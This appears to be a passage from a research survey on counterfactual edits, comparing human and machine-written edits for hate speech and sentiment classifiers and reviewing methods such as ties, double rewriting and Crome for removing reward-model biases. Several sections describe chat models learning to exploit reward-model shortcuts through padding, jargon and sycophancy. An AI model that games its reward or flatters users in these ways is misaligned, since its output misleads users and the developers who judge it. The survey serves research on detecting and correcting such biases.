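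The share of annotators who consider a text wrong still doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that annotators fall into two equal groups and all of them consider the original text wrong. After an edit, the first group considers it acceptable, while the second still considers it wrong. The share who consider it wrong falls from 100% to 50%, which would also happen if every annotator had become unsure and guessed. Recording which annotator gave each verdict distinguishes these situations and lets a model predict each group's answer separately. But when a platform has to keep or remove a post, somebody still has to decide whose verdict to follow.

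## Human editors and machine editors

A program could write the edits, but people have to read them to judge them. With either kind of editor, the opposite label must apply to the new text, nothing else may change, and the edits must vary enough to cover many relevant features. A program can produce as many variants as needed and count the words it changes, but it is less clear whether it can detect when a label has flipped.

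### Style transfer and antonyms

Style transfer programs rewrite a text to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, while keeping the content. In their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues used four such programs to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent after training on the original reviews plus each kind of edit.

| Training reviews | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
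|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals and style transfer, best program | 78.4 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| Originals and style transfer, worst program | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Same number of reviews, all originals | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

On Amazon reviews, models trained on human edits scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher than models trained on edits from the four programs, and all four programs' edits did worse than extra unedited examples. But on tweets, edits from two of the programs did better than extra unedited examples by almost seven points, so even crude edits sometimes helped.

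Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced words with their antonyms. To find the words that decide the label, their program took each word with a large weight in a linear classifier and searched for two texts with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from one such word in each, like "an amazing book" and "a boring book". If it found a close enough match, it treated the word as relevant, replaced it with an antonym and reversed the label. This turned "a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive example that still contained "free", a word the classifier had wrongly learned to associate with bad reviews.

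They also tried having people choose the words. The table shows the accuracy of the linear classifier on film reviews.

| Added to the original reviews | Original test reviews | Human-edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonym edits, words chosen by the program | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonym edits, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 |

Antonym swaps based on a list of 282 words worked nearly as well on edited reviews as more than a thousand human edits, but lost 4.5 points on the original reviews. This comparison favours antonyms, because a classifier that weights single words can't learn much from a sarcastic edit or a change of perspective. With a small neural network, the lead of human edits on edited reviews grew from 1.2 points to 6.4. Wang and Culotta did not test on unedited texts from a new source, where human edits had most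 clearly outperformed ordinary data.

### Three machine editors against people

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison of human and machine edits for value judgments. It compares the human edits in the sexism and hate speech datasets with edits of the same originals by three programs. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences in one of eight ways, such as adding a negation or replacing a word. Its input doesn't specify which label to change. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and Flan-T5, a smaller open model, received instructions close to those given to crowd workers.

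Polyjuice changed the message "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still sexist. ChatGPT rewrote the message to say that the speaker had no preference between female and male engineering teachers.

The programs did not always produce an edit. Of 1,244 sexist messages, ChatGPT gave a usable reply to 1,242. Flan-T5 gave one to 1,141, after the researchers discarded cases in which it returned the original unchanged. Polyjuice returned nothing for 553.

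Sen and colleagues gave every classifier the same amount of training data, with the same shares of edits as in their 2021 study. They trained RoBERTa five times on each version and tested it on HateCheck, three other sexism datasets and four other hate speech datasets.

On average across these tests, human edits produced the best hate speech classifier, and a mixture of human and machine edits produced the best sexism classifier. ChatGPT's edits were fairly close to human edits in effectiveness, especially for sexism, while those of Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did badly. The main results were similar for two other kinds of classifier.

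Sen and colleagues found that checked human edits worked better than unchecked machine edits, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the edits. Earlier researchers had checked the human edits and removed invalid ones, whereas Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked and assumed that every label had flipped. Checking may account for much of the difference in results.

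### Edits that do not flip the label

Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each program for each task, without looking at the originals, to find out how often the assumption was wrong. Across the three programs, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not flipped the label. ChatGPT failed in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits, which implies that the other two programs averaged failure rates of about 79% and 84% on the same tasks.

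Many of the failures were small changes in the wrong place. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is still a stereotype. Polyjuice changed a sentence saying that women should not cut men's hair to say that men should not.

In the linear model, random failures in 42% of edits would lower the weight on the relevant feature from 0.5 to about 0.3 without restoring the shortcut. But the failures in these data weren't random. A program that keeps reversing comparisons between men and women trains the classifier to wrongly treat such comparisons as harmless in one direction.

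Refusals probably help explain why ChatGPT failed more often for hate speech. The sexism task only required it to make messages harmless, but the hate speech task also required it to write hateful ones. It sometimes complied and sometimes refused, even with the same instructions. Sen and colleagues filtered out refusals by searching for a stock phrase, but this missed some that were worded differently, so the training data included polite apologies labelled as hate speech.

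A measure of "difficulty" made these errors easier to find. It compares how likely a model thinks the recorded label is with and without the text:

score = log₂ [ P(label, given the text) / P(label, without the text) ]

A high score means the text makes the label easy to predict. A negative score means the text makes the label look less likely, which often means the label is wrong. Flan-T5's edit about risk-taking scored −1.9, so the text made the label "not sexist" about a quarter as likely as it was without the text. Among the hate speech edits, four of the five lowest scores were for ChatGPT's refusals. Someone with little time to check edits could start with the lowest scores, though an unusual but valid edit may also score low.

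ChatGPT was less successful at following the instruction to change little. It changed an average of 11.6 words or punctuation marks per sexism edit and 14.5 per hate speech edit, compared with 2.4 and 6.7 for people. Polyjuice changed fewer than two, which was often too few to affect the verdict.

### Newer editors

Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now build checks and retries into the editing process. *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a method for inference. It works in four steps:

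1. A trained classifier picks the three phrases in the premise that receive the most attention in its last layer.
2. A language model writes several replacements for each phrase, aiming for a different label.
3. The classifier scores each replacement by how much it raises the probability of that label. A high-scoring edit and a low-scoring one form a preference pair.
4. The language model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better text in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. It then writes the final edits, and the classifier filters them.

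On 20,000 ambiguous sentence pairs from SNLI, RoBERTa's F1 was 58.3 without edits, 61.3 with the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, and 64.9 with edits by a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The higher score with machine edits may not mean that those edits were better, because Zhang and colleagues don't show that they added equal numbers of human and machine edits. The machine also edited the ambiguous examples themselves, whereas the human edits came from a different sample of SNLI. GPT-4 rated the human edits slightly higher for fluency, realism and conciseness (4.22 out of 5, against 4.12 for the machine edits).

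*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) lets a language model revise an edit that fails to change a classifier's predicted label. After each failed attempt, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced its prediction, or a written criticism. The process stops at the first success, because further revision often undid successful edits.

This study also compared training data edited by humans with training data edited by OLMo2, an open model with seven billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best of six kinds of feedback in each column.

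| Training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, human-edited | Inference, original | Inference, human-edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| With human edits | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| With machine edits | 93.1 | 90.9 | 44.1 | 36.9 |

For film reviews, training on a small model's edits worked nearly as well as training on human edits, even though people had edited the test reviews. For inference, the model's edits worked far less well than human edits. When the model edited premises instead of hypotheses, training on its edits gave slightly lower accuracy than training on the originals alone. A stronger model might do better. The human-edited tests give human training edits some advantage, but a 20-point gap on inference is hard to explain by that advantage alone.

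The film review results also show that a classifier's predictions can be a poor measure of an edit's quality. Based on those predictions, all six kinds of feedback flipped at least 96% of the reviews, yet accuracy on human-edited reviews after training ranged from 71.1% to 90.9%, depending on the feedback. Wang and colleagues count an edit as successful when it changes the classifier's prediction, but an edit can do that by exploiting one of the classifier's mistakes.

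In *Truth or Twist?*, 90 people checked edits by five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They judged that between 42% and 73% of the sentiment edits had flipped the label, depending on the model and the prompting method. The range was 62% to 87% for news topics, and every rate was 100% for inference. Each figure comes from only 45 edits, but the low sentiment rates are striking because reversing a film review should be the easiest task for a machine. The largest model had the lowest sentiment rate, 42%, with one prompting method and a middling 62% with the other.

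Language models were poor substitutes for these human judges. They usually counted too many successes for sentiment and too few for inference, and even the best model differed from people by 22.8 points on average. The models that came closest were from a different family than the editor and had not been trained on the task's dataset. The human verdicts have problems too. In one edit of a baseball report, the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and his team ended a losing streak "in the stock market". According to the study, people may accept a new label because of such inserted words, which could explain the perfect score for inference.

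Many current methods nevertheless leave the checking of edits to models. Meisheri and colleagues confirm their rewrites of advertisements and comments by rerunning a model on them. In *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), the same language model writes three versions of a post with reversed sentiment and then helps choose the best. That study uses the edits for testing, so a wrong label would cause a correct answer to be marked as an error.

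None of these newer comparisons with human edits covers sexism or hate speech, so the 2023 study is still the closest evidence for value judgments. Its failure rates are probably out of date for the strongest models, but even a well-written edit may not change the verdict, so each one still needs checking.

### People who check and label

A machine can write the edits if people only check them. At ChatGPT's 2023 failure rates, people would have had to read about 116 sexism edits or 172 hate speech edits to keep 100 valid ones. *Labels or Input?* (2025) had people review 200 pairs, each with a hateful meme and a harmless machine-made version. The reviewers rated the harmless versions highly, but checking a sample of that size can only estimate the dataset's quality, not remove its errors.

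Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, used a small number of human labels to label more edits automatically. They edited sentences from film reviews with Polyjuice and did not assume that the label had flipped. People labelled 100 of the edits, and a second classifier learned from these to predict an edit's label. Its inputs were the edit, the original, the original's label and the main classifier's predictions. It then labelled another 900 edits, and the researchers trained the main classifier on all 1,000.

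The task is easier for a classifier trained on both versions, because it can learn what adding "supposed to be" does to "this movie was amazing". If it is trained only on "this movie was supposed to be amazing", it may rely on the last word. In the best version of the method, Polyjuice also focused on edits the model was uncertain about. The table shows error rates in percent on sources not used in training.

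| Labels for the edits | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits added | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Original label kept, unless the edit is a negation | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| First classifier's own prediction | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Second classifier | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Second classifier, uncertain edits preferred | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Poorly labelled edits did not help, so the labels mattered more than the additional text. On a separate set of edits, the scheme did about as well as having people label all 1,000. Balashankar and colleagues also compare their 7.2% error rate on IMDb with the 6.7% of a model trained with Kaushik and colleagues' human-edited reviews. That model had 3,400 training examples from IMDb, whereas the scheme used 1,000 machine edits of sentences from another collection. Balashankar and colleagues did not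 compare the scheme with an equal number of human edits or ordinary examples.

The scheme still depends on the variety of the edits. Removing all edits involving quantifiers from the training of both classifiers raised the error rate on such edits from 1.8% to 13.0%. No experiment covered edits on which annotators disagree. For a disputed value judgment, the second classifier would apply the views of whoever labelled the first 100 edits to the other 900.

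### Habits of a machine editor

Human editors have habits too, but 518 people wrote the film and inference edits in Kaushik and colleagues' dataset, whereas a single model can repeat the same habit thousands of times. In the 2023 study, the five hate speech edits that were easiest to learn all came from ChatGPT and contained the word "filthy". One of them attacked no group and only called the coronavirus a filthy disease. In two of the five easiest sexism edits, ChatGPT added the phrase "regardless of gender" or a close variant.

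A classifier could learn to treat "filthy" as a sign of hate and such phrases as a sign of harmlessness. ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier to learn than people's but less useful on new sources, as we would expect if they contained giveaway words. The refusals and failed flips would also have made them less useful, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm the habits did. Machine editors can also reinforce a shortcut that human editors create. Hateful edits that added an identity word were especially easy to learn, and they strengthen the association between minorities and hate that causes false alarms.

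Letting a classifier guide the edits carries a different risk. Zhang and colleagues have their editor change the phrases that receive the most attention from the classifier they want to improve. If that classifier relies on a spurious feature, the editor may change the feature along with the label, which would preserve the shortcut. The earlier noise test gives some reason for concern, because words chosen by attention did not behave like the words human editors chose. Still, the method raised F1 on MNLI by about two points, so any such harm did not outweigh the benefits there.

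Fluent writing also doesn't guarantee useful edits. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, a language model swapped the groups named in Dutch texts and produced better Dutch than two other methods, whose sentences were sometimes ungrammatical or made no sense. Training on the clumsier edits improved fairness, but training on the language model's edits did not.

One easy remedy is to edit examples in both directions. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to do this for sexism, which avoids the one-way editing in the crowd workers' data. It also tells the model which words to change, based on the parts of speech that most affect a classifier's accuracy, so the edits still depend on that classifier. Another remedy is to mix edits from several sources, which makes the words one editor uses most often less likely to dominate. This may be why the mixture worked best for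 sexism in 2023.

Testing a classifier on a different editor's edits can show whether it has only learned the first editor's style. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* trained classifiers on machine edits and tested them on human ones. Accuracy generally rose on topic classification but fell on English inference. People who check edits one at a time will miss this problem, since "filthy" looks natural in any single hateful sentence. To catch it, they would also have to count how often each word appears under each label across the dataset.

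## Reward models: what pairs teach when answers are compared

A classifier judges one text at a time, while a reward model learns to score answers from preference pairs. Developers then train chat models to earn high scores, so a chat model can learn the reward model's shortcuts. If longer answers win most comparisons, for example, the chat model may learn to pad its answers. Edited pairs can also help reward models, but a pair that would remove a shortcut from a classifier may not remove it from a reward model.

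### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

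Training adjusts the model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. In a linear model, each pair pushes the weight of a feature by an amount proportional to

(1 − P) × (feature in the chosen answer − feature in the rejected answer)

where P is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. A choice the model already expected therefore has little effect.

### Shared features cancel

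A linear reward model might have two features, accuracy (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) and length in hundreds of words. In this example, both weights start at 1, so a hundred extra words raise the reward as much as being correct does. The table shows how different pairs would change the weights.

| Pair | Push on accuracy | Push on length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins and is 100 words longer | +0.12 | +0.12 |
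| Correct answer wins, same length | +0.27 | 0 |
| Correct answer wins and is 100 words shorter | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Equally accurate, 100 words apart, labelled a tie | 0 | −0.23 |

The second row is the closest to a minimal pair with a label-changing edit. Because the two answers have the same length, length drops out of the formula, and training on the pair does not directly reduce the reward model's preference for longer answers.

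Pairs affect a classifier differently because it scores each text separately. Suppose it gives praise and the word "horror" a weight of 1 each, and it trains on a favourable horror review (praise = 1) and its edited, unfavourable version (praise = −1). It gives the favourable review an 88% probability of being positive and the unfavourable one 50%. The favourable review pushes the weight of "horror" up by 0.12 and the unfavourable one pushes it down by 0.50, so the pair weakens the shortcut.

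Matched pairs can still help a reward model indirectly. Suppose the correct answer in every original pair is also 100 words longer, and it wins 90% of the time. These data determine only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length, which is log 9, or about 2.2. If both weights start at zero, training splits the sum equally, so length gets a weight of 1.1. Adding pairs of equal length in which the correct answer also wins 90% of the time raises the weight on accuracy to 2.2. The original pairs then push the weight on length down to zero, because accuracy already accounts for their win rate.

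This doesn't work if annotators like length for its own sake. Suppose the data also include equally accurate answers, and the answer with 100 extra words wins 75% of those comparisons. The weight on length is then log 3, or about 1.1, and no number of pairs matched on length will change it. Adding an equal number of ties lowers it to 0.51, and more ties would shrink it further but never reverse it. Adding an equal number of pairs in which the longer answer loses, instead of ties, reverses it to −0.51, so the model scores shorter answers higher.

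Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, identify two similar ways a model can learn a shortcut. A spurious feature can predict the preferred answer directly, or it can correlate with a relevant feature, so that the model attributes some of the relevant feature's effect to it. Both depend on where the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove the shortcut.

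### What a tie teaches

A tie is the counterpart of a label-preserving edit, since the two answers differ in something that should not affect their scores. The usual training loss treats it as half a win for each answer:

tie loss = −½ [ log P(A beats B) + log P(B beats A) ]

The loss on a tie is lowest when the two answers' scores are equal. If the scores differ by m, the tie pushes each feature's weight by ½ tanh(m/2) times the answers' difference in that feature, in the direction that brings the scores closer together. If the model already scores the answers equally, the tie therefore leaves the weights unchanged.

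Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Selective Tie Learning* to choose among candidate ties. They score each pair with a model trained on the ordinary data and keep those with the largest score gaps. To test the method, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, which applies the same formula without a separate reward model. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine which hotel is better, but seven other details, such as the building's age, are associated with the better hotel in the training data and the worse one in the test.

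A rule created the ties by replacing those seven details in the better hotel's profile. With 500 ties chosen by score gap, the model picked the right hotel 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Both tasks demonstrate the mechanism cleanly, but the researchers knew exactly what to change because they had planted the spurious features themselves, and the spurious features in real answers are rarely known in advance.

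Somebody also has to judge that two answers are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work on ties, the researchers accept that ties cannot take a model beyond what the labeller can assess. If a careful reader can tell good answers from merely impressive ones, ties chosen by that reader can make a model rely less on whatever impresses a hasty reader. They won't remove errors that the careful reader also makes.

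### Rewriting twice to measure a bias

Before correcting a preference for length, developers need to know how strong it is. They cannot measure it by comparing the average scores of long and short answers, because long answers may also be better. They can have a language model shorten an answer and compare the two scores, but the rewrite may also change other things. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever they had asked it to change.

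Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites. One of their tests measured whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. The researchers added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no errors, scored −5.6. Comparing only these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite, which started with a vowel again but had no errors, also scored −5.6, so the true effect was zero.

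The method gives a correct average under two assumptions. Accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. The second assumption resembles the additivity that Kagan attacked in moral philosophy. It could fail if, for example, a typing error affects the score more in a formal answer than in a chatty one.

Across several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They also examined a model trained to remove several biases, including length. It had improved less than it seemed, and it may have begun to penalise complexity. Adding ties or penalties to correct an overestimated bias could cause harm.

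### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues applied double rewriting to five suspected biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote both versions of each answer. In their example for jargon, exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure in the plain answer and "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the other.

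The researchers made 100 pairs for each bias and collected three human judgments of each pair. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the biases, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language research. On average, four open reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose lists 89.5% of the time, but largely agreed with people on those pairs.

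The human majorities were often narrow. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, so one different vote could have changed most of those results. A model can disagree with these majorities fairly often without having a serious bias.

The training data probably explain part of the models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four models, the labels favoured the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Although the labels favoured jargon only slightly, the models reacted to it far more strongly than people did.

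To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer showed the bias. GPT-4o then rewrote only the rejected answer to add the bias. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per bias and trained the reward models further on them, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary examples. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Their scores on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, hardly changed.

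These pairs are not strictly minimal, because the two answers already differed in quality and the edit adds a second difference, as in the third row of the earlier table. A truly minimal pair would compare an answer with a biased version of itself. The design guarantees that training pushes directly against the bias. But the biased answer always loses, even though people sometimes prefer the longer answer or the list.

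The results for each bias fit that concern. The table shows changes in percentage points after retraining.

| Bias | Biased answer preferred | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

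After retraining, the models favored all five features less, but they moved clearly closer to human judgment on only two, and the researchers supplied the human judgments for one of those. Before retraining, the models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so retraining probably overcorrected on both. The drop from 39.4% to 32.5% averages two large improvements and three changes that could be due to chance.

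*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of training pair but first searches for the biases. It generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, collects those that seem unrelated to quality, adds the corresponding features to rejected answers, and retrains the model. It therefore depends less on a list of biases that researchers wrote in advance, though someone must still decide which explanations describe a bias.

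### Crome: better, worse and beside the point

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, doesn't require a list of biases at all. It asks what makes an answer good and leaves the spurious features unnamed, much as the editor of a film review can cancel a genre shortcut without noticing it. The method has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, names the qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
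2. It rewrites answers to change one quality at a time, improving weak answers and spoiling good ones. An improved answer should beat its original, and an original should beat its spoiled version.
3. The researchers place pairs of answers, both edited and original, under an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.
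5. They train on the original pairs and the new ones, using the usual loss for wins and the tie loss for ties.

The third step compensates for the cancellation problem and for careless edits. Suppose the language model makes an explanation of photosynthesis clearer but also longer. The clearer answer wins under the original question, which rewards both changes. Under a question about tax law, neither answer is useful, so the two tie. Clarity about photosynthesis should not matter there, so the tie counteracts only the preference for length. This reasoning does not always hold, because some qualities matter whatever the question. An insulting answer is arguably worse than a polite one even when both are off topic.

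The table shows the RewardBench accuracy, in percent, of Bradley-Terry reward models built on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that moves answers between prompts without rewriting them.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
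| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome's advantage came mostly from safety, and it did worse than RRM on the harder chat comparisons. With this Gemma model, a version that reads both answers together and picks one had a larger average gain over RRM (5.3 points, compared with 2.0), but with two other base models its gain was smaller. The study's headline figures are gains of up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 on safety, but the largest gains over RRM in its main results table are 5.5 and 12.4.

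The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced parts of the method, show that the ties matter. Training only on improved and spoiled answers gave the lowest scores of any variant on both RewardBench and reWordBench, which checks whether a reward model keeps its ranking after changes such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text. We would expect this from the linear model, because an edit that changes only accuracy does not directly weaken other preferences, and an edit that also adds length may strengthen an unwanted preference for length.

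The best kind of tie depended on the test. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Labelling a simple paraphrase as a tie helped too, but paraphrasing can accidentally change the content, and it may not produce the variety of styles found in real use.

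Gemini, the stronger model that wrote the edits, could have passed its own knowledge to the reward model through them. To check this, the researchers replaced it with Gemma 3, a smaller open model. The version of Crome that reads both answers together then scored 85.2% on RewardBench, down from 87.8% with Gemini but still above RRM's 82.5%. The editor's ability therefore accounts for part of the gain but not all of it. The ordinary reward model trained on fewer pairs, so these comparisons don't show how many extra ordinary pairs would have had the same effect.

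### Methods without rewriting, or without new labels

Moving answers between prompts takes much less work than rewriting them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, expanded a dataset of 700,000 preference pairs by also matching each prompt with answers written for other prompts. They labelled an answer written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, even if annotators had rejected it in its original pair. They labelled two answers written for other prompts as a tie. After they removed most of the new pairs that were already easy for the reward model, 2.4 million examples remained. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose 14 points on hard chat but fell four on reasoning.

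Leaving out the ties made little difference, which seems to conflict with Crome's results. A possible reason, based on the linear model, is that an answer borrowed from a random prompt is about as likely to be longer than the proper answer as shorter, so the longer answer already loses in many of the new pairs. About 60% of the winners in the original data were longer, and the new pairs brought that share closer to half. Crome's improved and spoiled answers don't have this accidental balance in length.

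These borrowed answers can be so obviously wrong that a model learns little about close comparisons, but they do teach it to use the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers. The ordinary reward model came to favour answers with the phrase, while the model trained on shuffled answers was more resistant.

*DynaCF*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), uses edits only to find suspicious training pairs. Fixed rules remove headings, filler, flattering phrases or surplus length from the chosen answer. If the edit sharply reduces or reverses the reward model's preference for that answer, the preference probably rests on presentation, and the original pair gets less weight in training. A pair can lose at most 90% of its weight. The method repeats the check as the model learns. Calculating the weights only once, before training,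 gave worse results than ordinary training, because a model that has learned nothing yet has no shortcuts to detect.

A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters improved from 69.0% to 73.1% accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, and from 41.3% to 50.0% on its hardest comparisons. An eight-billion-parameter model gained about half as much. Adding the edited pairs as training examples, with their original winners, lowered the smaller model's average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when those pairs were given more weight.

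The cancellation argument may explain these differences. When a long winning answer is trimmed to roughly the length of its rival, the two answers no longer differ much in length, so training on the pair does almost nothing directly to reduce a preference for length. The differences are small and could partly be chance, but they suggest that an edit that helps diagnose a shortcut can still be nearly useless for removing it.

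*HARVE* (2026) also avoids retraining. It starts with 1,203 matched pairs, each containing a good answer and one that exploits a weakness of reward models. The pairs cover 13 kinds of exploit. It uses a small number of them to find directions in a reward model's internal activity that distinguish the exploitative answers, then removes those directions from the final weights that turn the activity into a score. In the two-feature example, this would mean setting the weight on length to zero by hand. Across eight reward models, the method improved resistance to the exploits more than retraining did and preserved general ability.

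The main methods differ in who or what makes the edits, and in what the edits are for.

| Work | Editor | Edit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | GPT-4o | Changes an attribute, then changes it back | Measurement |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o | Adds a bias to the rejected answer | Edited answer loses |
| *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Improves or spoils one quality | Wins, losses and ties |
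| Liu and colleagues, *RRM* | Rule | Moves answers to other prompts | Losses and ties |
| Liu and colleagues, *DynaCF* | Rules | Simplifies the chosen answer's presentation | Weights for existing pairs |
| Moya and colleagues | Rules | Replaces planted features | Ties |

People wrote none of these edits. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people judged the test pairs but were not asked to check the label on each new training pair. The experiments therefore test whether edited pairs work for reward models, but not whether human editing adds anything.

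### Do chat models behave better?

A higher benchmark score for a reward model is weak evidence that it will train a better chat model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest chat model. A benchmark tests the reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a chat model in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards whatever the reward model overvalues.

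The RRM study also trained chat models by DPO, using each reward model to choose the better and worse of the chat model's own answers. The table shows how often a language model rated the trained models' answers above GPT-4's, with and without a statistical correction for length. ODIN is an alternative method that learns a separate score for length and discards it.

| Reward model | Wins, corrected for length | Wins, uncorrected | Average characters |
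|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

The answers became almost 30% shorter without becoming less attractive, which is a real improvement. But the uncorrected win rate rose by only two points, so most of the 19-point gain in the first column comes from answers being shorter but equally appealing. ODIN achieved much of that gain without any new pairs.

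The evidence for Crome comes from best-of-N selection, in which a chat model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. When the reward models chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9%, and called the rest ties. Crome's picks also solved more school mathematics problems, where the right answer is known, and complied with fewer harmful requests while refusing harmless ones about as often. These two results are more convincing than GPT-4's preferences, because language models that judge answers have biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three such judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Selection is a milder test than training, though, because the chat model never learns to exploit the reward.

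*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that chat models improved after deliberately misleading answers were added to the reward model's training data, and that RRM's shuffled answers were effective too.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each token (a word or word fragment) it produced. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed the decline. Training without the penalty left both confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels.

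One likely reason is that expressing doubt adds words, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The experiment used a penalty rather than edited pairs, so it does not show that pairs cause the same problem. Pairs in which the longer answer always loses could plausibly cause it, because they also discourage length regardless of what the extra words are for.

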